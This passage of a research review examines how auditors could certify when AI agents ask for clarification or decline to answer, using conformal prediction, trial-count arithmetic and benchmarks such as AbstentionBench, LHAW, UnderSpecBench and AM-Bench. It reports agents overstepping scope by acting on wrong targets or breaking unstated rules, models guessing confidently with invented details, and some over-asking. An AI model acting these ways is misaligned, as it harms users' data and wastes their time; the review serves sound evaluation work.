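The guarantee comes from counting. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 361 in 401 chance of making the cut, which means that the set contains the right action at least 90 per cent of the time. The technical condition is that the cases are exchangeable: shuffling the old and new ones together would make no statistical difference. (For a fixed set of 400 cases the figure varies a little, so Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off to be 99 per cent sure of reaching the target.)

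Some of Ren and colleagues' tests involved unstated preferences, such as which side a person had in mind when asking for a block "next to" a bowl. In a kitchen test with a target success rate of 85 per cent, the robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of cases with human help and 62 per cent without it, and it asked for help in 67 per cent. When they substituted GPT-3.5, which was less suited to the task, the method still met the target, but the robot asked in 86 per cent of cases. The guarantee therefore limits wrong actions but not unnecessary requests for help.

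It also has two gaps that a regulator would need to close. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option from the set, but real employees will sometimes pick the wrong one. And the 90 per cent is an average over all requests, so the rate could be 98 per cent for file names and only 50 per cent for deletions. Destructive actions would therefore need their own calibration cases.

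Later work applies related ideas to software agents. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains the agent's behaviour and the threshold together, to reach a chosen reliability at the lowest cost. *SafeCommit* (2026) shows how much an agent with a certificate can gain from asking a question. When the agent could not ask anything, it fell back in 52.8 per cent of episodes and completed 44.7 per cent of tasks. One targeted question raised completion to 95.1 per cent and cut fallbacks to 2.4 per cent, with almost no increase in unsafe actions. Each question in the benchmark had a yes-or-no answer that was always correct, which made the test easier.

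### How many clean trials

A limit on under-asking calls for simpler arithmetic. If an agent fails to ask with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can rule out any *p* that makes this less than 5 per cent, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation is known as the rule of three. By this arithmetic, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a bound of 1 per cent requires 299 trials with no failure, and a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a looser claim, a bound of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, requires 45 trials with no failure, or 77 with one.

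A rule that allows no failures will often reject good products. An agent that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Developers will want to retake the test, so a certifier would have to count their attempts. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time passes about one attempt in twenty, so after 14 attempts on fresh cases it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

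Auditors need a separate sample to measure over-asking. Even if GPT-4o had completed all 24 safe scenarios in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's study, its true failure rate on such scenarios could still have been as high as nearly 12 per cent.

Trials must also be independent, but test writers often produce them by rewording a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 299 trials provide as much information as about 157 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues also do not count repeated runs of one case as new cases.

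Their procedure for systems that do make mistakes would suit a certifier. They chose each system's confidence threshold on 375 cases, froze it, and tested it on another 375. To qualify, the 95 per cent lower bound on reliability had to clear the target. One system, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2 per cent against a target of 76, but its lower bound was 72.5, so it failed. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

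coverage × (agent's success rate) + (1 − coverage) × (reviewer's success rate),

and Chatrath and colleagues assumed 90 per cent for the reviewer instead of measuring it. Under that assumption no agent in the study could have qualified for a target above 90 per cent.

A small failure rate can still produce frequent failures. At a 1 per cent failure rate, an office that sends 100 ambiguous deletion requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong deletion. For tasks with several stages, the calculation also depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous four-stage task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, ten clean trials at each stage support a claim of at most 1 per cent risk over 169 later attempts. If the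 agent keeps its progress, the same trials support that claim for only ten attempts.

### New users, new tasks

All these figures depend on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an office agent fails to ask on 0.5 per cent of short requests and 20 per cent of requests that refer to an earlier conversation. If 1 per cent of the test cases refer to an earlier conversation and the rest are short requests, its failure rate is about 0.7 per cent. If 30 per cent of a new department's requests refer to one, the rate is over 6 per cent, although the software is unchanged. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the two sets of cases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rely on a similar link, and they state that the audit does not test it.

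A calibration guarantee can fail even on identical questions if their context changes. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that conformal prediction's guaranteed 90 per cent coverage fell to 74 per cent when models also saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

A certificate would therefore have to name the users and tasks it covers as well as the software version. Chatrath and colleagues have a workable rule for renewals, which requires a new test if the agent, its harness, its tools or the population of cases changes materially, but requires only a new calculation if the target changes. An agent that learns about its user would also need retesting on a schedule.

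### What counts as the right answer

Using any of the formulas above requires knowing whether the agent was right. When the agent is guessing at a preference, the correct answers have to come from people, and there are three obvious ways to collect them.

The cheapest method is later approval, in which the auditor shows users what the agent did and asks whether they wanted it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a strong reason for caution. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice, but on some trials the page showed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and many defended the text they had turned down. The responses were unfamiliar and the participants had little at stake, so an employee looking at their own customer list would probably notice more. Still, later approval is likely to overstate how often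 the agent did what users wanted. In the first example of this section, some of the 70 approvals may have come from users who wanted something else.

An auditor can instead have users write down exactly what they want before they see the agent's proposal, and then give the agent only their short, ambiguous request. Ren and colleagues envisage something similar for home robots, with people stating their true intentions while the robot collects calibration cases. A written record prevents users from later revising what they wanted to match what the agent did, but it is less reliable when their preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of responses after three days. The choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

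The third source is a panel, whose verdict depends heavily on who sits on it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Checking raters for consistency doesn't fully solve the problem, because two people can each apply the word "helpful" consistently and mean different things by it.

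Taking the majority view as correct also breaks the calibration measures. Suppose 60 of 100 panellists think "no longer need" means closed accounts, and an agent gives that reading a probability of 60 per cent. The agent matches the panel exactly, but scoring against the majority treats that reading as always right, so 60 per cent confidence counts as a 40-point error. Baan and colleagues showed this on a set of language questions with 100 human votes each, where a perfect predictor of the votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. They propose comparing the predicted probabilities with the full split of votes. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) proposes a smaller fix, replacing acc_b in the ECE formula with the average share of votes in the bin.

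These repairs suit a system that serves the general public, but they can give misleading results for a personal agent. Such an agent may have learned from experience that this employee always uses the phrase to mean duplicates. It would then be right to give that reading a probability of 95 per cent, but an auditor using the panel's votes would mark it down.

For a pass-or-fail test, written intentions seem the best of the three, provided the users care about the outcome. A panel is more useful for judging whether the request was ambiguous. If strangers with the same context split 60 to 40 over its meaning, an agent with no other information should have asked, whichever reading the user had in mind. Later approval is easy enough to collect in daily use, and a sudden fall in the approval rate would be informative even if the rate is too high overall.

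Errors in the answer key also limit what a large sample can prove. If 2 per cent of the recorded intentions are wrong, a flawless agent has about a 1 in 400 chance of being marked correct on 299 cases in a row. An auditor can reduce these errors by keeping only cases in which users know firmly what they want but their words fail to convey it. That excludes the employee who has never thought about which records to keep and may form a preference only when the agent asks.

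## Experiments on whether language models decline to answer when unsure

Researchers who study abstention have mostly used factual quiz questions, which avoid most of these problems with the answer key because the right answer does not depend on who is asking. Their results show how language models behave when auditing is about as easy as it can be, but not whether an agent knows what its user wants.

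### Questions without a good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a baseline that later studies often cite, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of some maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

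Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88 per cent of a sample. The definition of abstention was broad, covering caveats and remarks that something was missing as well as "I don't know". The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

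Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to a correct answer, cut abstention by 24 per cent on average. That average covers only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with the model it was trained from. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, it got more maths problems right but abstained no more often, and on one dataset it abstained less. There was often doubt in the written reasoning, but the final answer was definite and sometimes relied on an invented value for a detail missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite, confident answers. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain made models abstain more often when they should, with little increase in needless abstention.

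Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three newer commercial models on one dataset from each of the benchmark's six categories. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Category | Why the model should abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | 100 | 95.7 | 82.6 |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | 55.6 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
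| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | 73.2 | 35.7 | 19.6 |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | 85.7 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a key detail | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
| Underspecified intent | The asker's meaning is unclear | 100 | 84.3 | 96.1 |

The samples were small. The subjective scores are consistent with a set of 14 questions, in which case a single reply would move the score by seven points. The stale scores may also be too harsh, because a model with more recent training data may give the current answer and need not abstain. The models' weakness on questions with missing details looks better supported, as all three answered about a third of the unsolvable maths problems. Training seems able to reduce this weakness. After Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to abstain, it did so on over 97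 per cent of such problems.

All three companies have since released newer models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a comparable test with somewhat later scores, penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, it has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero.

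The website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" on this test of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates make sense as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. The website treats them as shares of all questions, which cannot be right because it also lists GPT-5.5 as answering 57 per cent correctly. If the first reading is correct, GPT-5.5 got about 37 per cent of all questions wrong and declined about 6 per cent. These second-hand figures suggest that leading models still differ widely in how often they decline when they don't know the answer.

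### Telling the model how it will be marked

Most benchmarks give a model a reason to guess, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or no answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was minimal. The team had made the same argument in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

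Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how ranking by accuracy can mislead a buyer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was right on 20.6 per cent and wrong on 76.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 per cent, wrong on 20.8 per cent, and declined to answer the rest. O4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the marking scheme as part of the question. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining scores *t*, a number between 0 and 1. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* from answering and *t* from abstaining, so it should answer only if

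*p* > *t*.

The prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated threshold, such as 75 per cent. This leads to the same decisions as the marking scheme that Tan and colleagues describe, except that here the model is shown the scheme.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the two answers disagree. The scores below are for *t* = 0.5, converted to a scale on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0.

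| Model | Scheme not stated | Scheme stated | Scheme stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the scoring scheme helped every model. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold *t* increased. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models without the safeguard still answered so often that they scored below zero, and they would have done better by declining every question.

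Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A developer could set one in the harness instead, but an auditor would then need to know what it was. Test prompts can also encourage guessing. The prompt in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a version of the same kind of quiz, describes the test as "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a low abstention rate under such a prompt would not show how often the model declines in normal use.

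### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

A model might abstain too rarely because it is overconfident or because it doesn't act on its doubts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from three benchmarks, ranging from school maths to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99 per cent sure.

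Neither the models' abstention rate nor their reported confidence changed much as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence in only 12 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues explicitly instructed the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this had a negligible effect.

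They then applied the correct threshold themselves, discarding any answer for which the model's stated confidence fell below it. This improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, the score for declining every question. An outside rule like this can make a system act on its stated confidence, but it can't make that confidence accurate. None of the ten models scored above zero, because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89 per cent confidence on average, with an expected calibration error of about 50 points.

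These results differ from those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models abstained more as the stakes rose. Wang and colleagues used harder questions and mostly smaller, cheaper models. The prompts also differed, since Kalai and colleagues' prompt states the probability below which to abstain, while RiskEval varies a penalty. None of these studies ran both prompts on the same current models, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. It would be risky for an auditor to assume that a system that responds to one description of the stakes will respond to another.

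### Abstaining without responding to the stakes

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested how much the wording matters. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial agents. Moon gave them 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme, and in half the runs added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average percentage of questions on which they abstained.

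| | No scheme stated | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The stated stakes therefore had almost no influence on the models, but an auditor who looked only at the 91 per cent would have concluded that they were cautious.

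Abstention may have had little room to rise from 93 per cent, so Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38 to 66 per cent of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon also used a consistency check that would suit an audit. If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the marking scheme, it should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5 per cent of questions, and one of them did so on 40 per cent. Some of these reversals may not be errors, because random variation or a change in confidence could also produce them.

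The models may not have known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 small models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying the rule exactly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to estimate the probability that its own answers were correct, a higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points.

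As in RiskEval, applying the threshold outside the model gave more control. Moon calibrated the models' self-assessments on labelled questions and discarded answers whose calibrated confidence was below the threshold *t*. The share of questions answered fell from 46 to 17 to 4 per cent as *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. The method depended on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated on the TriviaQA quiz and applied the result to another quiz, PopQA, the system scored worse at *t* = 0.75 than if it had declined every question.

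Training was of limited help. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75, where it answered 1 per cent of questions. When the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" was placed before the question, it answered more than 93 per cent. A developer could easily add such a line to a product after certification, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Kalai and colleagues' larger models did respond to *t*, so Moon's numbers should not be read as estimates for commercial systems. But they do show that a model can abstain very often without responding usefully to the stakes, so an audit should not use the abstention rate as a pass mark.

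### A legal test with newer models

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models available in October 2026 on a task closer to professional work. Each model read passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, 5,314 in total, and had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cites that case for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings".

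Demir reports two kinds of error separately. A wrong pick means choosing a holding when none of the options is correct, which is like asking a human too rarely. A false abstention means choosing "none" when the correct holding is listed, which is like asking too often.

| Model | Wrong picks (%) | False abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 |
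| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1 | 26.2 |

The first four are ordinary language models. Jev is a "decision model", a newer type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks of all ten models in the study but also rejected about a quarter of the items that did have a correct holding. An auditor would rank Jev best of the five by the first column alone but last by the second alone.

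In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna for its confidence. The model chose a holding in 60 per cent of the items that had no correct one, and its average confidence in those wrong choices was 0.91. Abstaining whenever its confidence fell below 0.90 removed many of the wrong choices, but a developer can only find a suitable cut-off by testing on cases with known answers.

A second model can also catch some of these errors. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding on 18.4 per cent of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider gave the same one, the error rate fell to 9.4 per cent. But the share of items that went to a human even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. A lawyer would probably accept that trade-off, because a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and an unnecessary check takes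 a few minutes.

The language models in this study were mostly inexpensive, and Demir ran any that had a reasoning setting at the lowest level above none. Stronger settings might give better results. But these are current products, and the test told them explicitly that "none" was a possible answer. When no holding was correct, most of the models still chose one more than half the time.

### Three results to report separately

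For tests of this kind, Moon recommends reporting separately how often a system abstains, whether its decisions change with the stated stakes, and which items it answers. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a combined score would hide the bad result.

The abstention rate is the easiest to measure, but it needs to be split into cases that call for abstention and cases that don't, as Demir does. It also needs a definition of abstention. Moon found that for three of the four small model families, nearly every reply that the main grader counted as an abstention failed to say so in its first sentence, so a stricter grader that looked only at that sentence found almost none. A certificate would have to state which definition it uses. The stricter one would probably serve users better, since they may not notice a refusal in the third sentence.

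To measure how a model responds to stakes, an auditor must run the same items several times with different stated stakes. The auditor can then check whether the model abstains more often as the stakes rise, and count the items where it abstains at lower stakes but answers at higher ones.

To judge whether a system declines the right items, an auditor has to know which of the declined items it would have answered correctly. The auditor can find out by forcing a guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues do. The auditor can then compare the system with a simple rule that declines the same number of items, such as those with the lowest confidence. A system that discards more right answers than the rule does is choosing badly. This is the least stable of the three measurements. In Moon's study, the small models on average chose worse than one such rule, but the size of the gap depended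 heavily on the model and on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts.

### Why this does not measure preference uncertainty

All the experiments that state a threshold or a penalty apply it to the probability that an answer matches an answer key, which is the same for every user. The office agent needs to estimate the probability that it has understood this particular employee. A good score in the experiments is weak evidence that it can do so, because a model learns facts mostly from its training data, which contains nothing about what one employee means by "no longer need".

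"I don't know" may be the best reply to a question about an obscure birthday. But when a request is unclear, asking for clarification is better than refusing, because the user can usually supply what is missing. These tests end after one reply, so no user is there to answer if the model asks a question. Pan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

Two AbstentionBench categories come closest to testing preference uncertainty. "Underspecified intent" covers questions where it is unclear what the asker meant, which is a small-scale case of it. "Subjective" covers questions whose answers depend on personal viewpoint or experience. The newer models scored well on both, but the scores are weaker evidence than the category names suggest.

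Pan and colleagues tested how models handle underspecified intent using BBQ, a dataset that tests for social bias. In one BBQ question, quoted by Kalai and colleagues, witnesses saw a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The request is clear, but a fact about the crime is missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 100 per cent on this dataset is therefore very little evidence that it notices ambiguous requests. On a subjective question, a model can pass by saying that people disagree, without finding out what the user thinks. And because the benchmark accepts any caveat, "it depends what you mean" can earn as much credit as a question that sets out the two possible meanings.

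The method may carry over better than the scores. An auditor could tell the office agent that it loses 20 points for a wrong deletion and 1 for asking a question, so it should delete without asking only if it is at least 95 per cent confident. The auditor could then repeat the same ambiguous requests with a 2-point penalty for a wrong deletion. If the agent asks about a request under the lower penalty but deletes without asking under the higher one, something is wrong. This check doesn't require an answer key, so it works even if the employee hasn't yet decided which records to keep. An agent that always asks would pass, so the auditor would still need a limit on over-asking.

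## Experiments on whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

Unlike the abstention experiments, agent benchmarks include tools, actions with consequences and, in several cases, a simulated user who can answer questions. Researchers mostly build them by removing part of the instructions from a task that agents can already complete. They then observe whether the agent asks for the missing part or guesses it. Because the researchers chose what to remove, they know what the agent should have asked. An auditor using the same method would also know this, without interviewing anyone.

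### Removing information from a solvable task

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure that others can apply to their own tasks. The paper draws on three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real bugs to fix; and MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on a wide range of tools.

1. The researchers choose tasks that agents can do when the instructions are complete. On SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, each of three reference models had to succeed at least once in three attempts. Agents rarely finished TheAgentCompany tasks, so there the models only had to reach half the intermediate checkpoints on average.
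2. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and labels each one as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It also scores each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it). A high value of criticality × (1 − guessability) makes a piece a good candidate for removal.
3. The researchers delete one or two pieces.
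4. Agents attempt the damaged task several times with nobody to ask. If they always fail, the gap is "outcome-critical". If they sometimes succeed but the results vary, it is "divergent". If they always reach the same correct result, it is "benign". The researchers discard any task that has turned into a different but complete one, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".
5. The agent gets a tool for asking a simulated user. This is a language model that has the original instructions. It answers questions about the deleted pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.
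6. Agents attempt the task again, and the researchers divide the improvement by the number of questions.

The finished benchmark has 285 damaged tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The fourth step is the most useful for an audit because it uses trial results, rather than the wording of the instruction, to determine whether a question was necessary. However, the labels depend on which agents ran the trials. A gap that causes today's agents to fail may be benign for a later agent that searches the folders more thoroughly, so a certifier would have to repeat the trials from time to time.

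The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. "Asked" is the percentage of runs in which the model asked the user anything.

| Benchmark | Model | Complete instructions | Gap, no user | Gap, with user | Asked | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47.0 | 78.0 | 73 | 0.15 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46.0 | 72.0 | 63 | 0.16 |
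| | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42.0 | 74.0 | 97 | 0.07 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 73 | 0.17 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44.0 | 65.0 | 50 | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 | 0.08 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 18 | 0.24 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 | 0.04 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 | 0.04 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 32 | 0.10 |
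| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 12 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69.0 | 91.0 | 81 | 0.08 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 11 | 0.00 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Sonnet 4.5 put 186 questions to the user on MCP-Atlas and gained 32 points, which makes 0.17 per question. (That total is too low for a model that asked in 73 per cent of 300 runs, so the "asked" column may really count tasks.)

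These models are now several releases old. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on every benchmark. Another language model reviewed the runs that contained questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had over-asked in 38 per cent of its runs with questions, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models. The Gemini models tended to under-ask, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on SWE-Bench Pro.

Gain per question would be a poor measure for deciding whether a system passes an audit, because a model can score well on it while asking rarely and improving little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the table on TheAgentCompany, where it rarely asked and gained less than five points. Asking many questions on SWE-Bench Pro raised GPT-5.2's result by 22 points, the largest gain of any model on that benchmark. GPT-5.2 would probably be the better choice where a bad guess has serious consequences.

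How often an agent asks also depends on what it is told about its user. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was in the session waiting to help, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. It still distinguished between gaps, asking least about benign ones when the user was busy. But after certification, a company could add a short note about a busy user to the system prompt and cut its agent's questions by a third, from 186 without the note to 124 with it in this experiment.

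*LHAW* excludes requests that have several valid readings, such as "delete the customer records we no longer need". Its tasks are closer to a deletion request with the cut-off date removed. In a side experiment that replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions. When details were removed entirely, they sometimes noticed that something was missing. If that holds more widely, the customer-records request is harder than most of the benchmark's tasks.

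### Wrong targets and the size of the damage

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark of coding agents by Ji and colleagues, compares the state of the system before and after each run, because checking only whether an agent finished the job reveals little about what else it changed. It counts a wrong target when the agent changed an object the user did not mean, and an out-of-scope action when the agent did more than the job required, such as using an over-broad command on the right object. Each of its 69 task families has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they specify the action and the target, and in whether the system is contained or shared.

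The agents ran without any confirmation step. In runs where they acted, they broke at least one of the two limits 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the set-up. (The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of all runs, but the share of all runs in its results table is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.) Unclear targets caused most of the failures. When agents acted, they did exactly the right thing in 67.9 per cent of runs with a fully named target, but in only 8.6 per cent with the vaguest target. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from the surroundings and carried on.

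Under Chow's rule, an agent should ask more often when its actions could do more damage, but the potential for damage had almost no effect here. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent of runs on shared ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has a specific missing detail to ask about. An agent that finds three stale branches can ask which one the user means, but a warning that the system is shared signals danger without giving the agent such a detail. Very vague intent had a similar effect. In one set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose to 63.1 per cent as the intended action became less clear, then fell to 49.6 per cent at the vaguest level. This pattern is worrying for a legal duty to defer, because the cases that matter most to a regulator may be the ones that give the agent nothing obvious to ask about.

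### Unclear goals and unstated rules

The largest of these experiments, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), confirms the pattern for rules. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones. In each incomplete version, the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may do or open) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

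The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. A run completed the task if it produced the required result by the required steps, and it complied if it broke none of the constraints in the complete version of the instructions, whether or not the agent had seen them. Success required both. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask left the task incomplete.

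Huang, Li and colleagues then estimated what answers would have been worth. If *C* is 1 for a run in which the agent asked and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 if that run succeeded, and *F* is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task, the estimate for the run is

(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

A run in which the agent asked a question gets the result the agent would have had with full instructions. All figures in the table are percentages.

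| Gap | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

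Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Part of that drop reflects good behaviour, because it includes runs in which the agents asked and waited. Unclear context also reduced completion, and it raised the amount of text the agents processed by more than 60 per cent, probably because they compared possible sources.

When constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. A customer who checked only whether the work was done would have missed these violations.

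Answering the agents' questions would have raised compliance only slightly, from an estimated 46.6 to 50.8 per cent when constraints were ambiguous and from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent when they were missing. These estimates are generous because they assume that an agent that asked only about a file format would also learn the access rules. Most violations would remain because the agents seldom asked questions. When goals were missing, they asked often enough for answers to nearly triple success, from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent.

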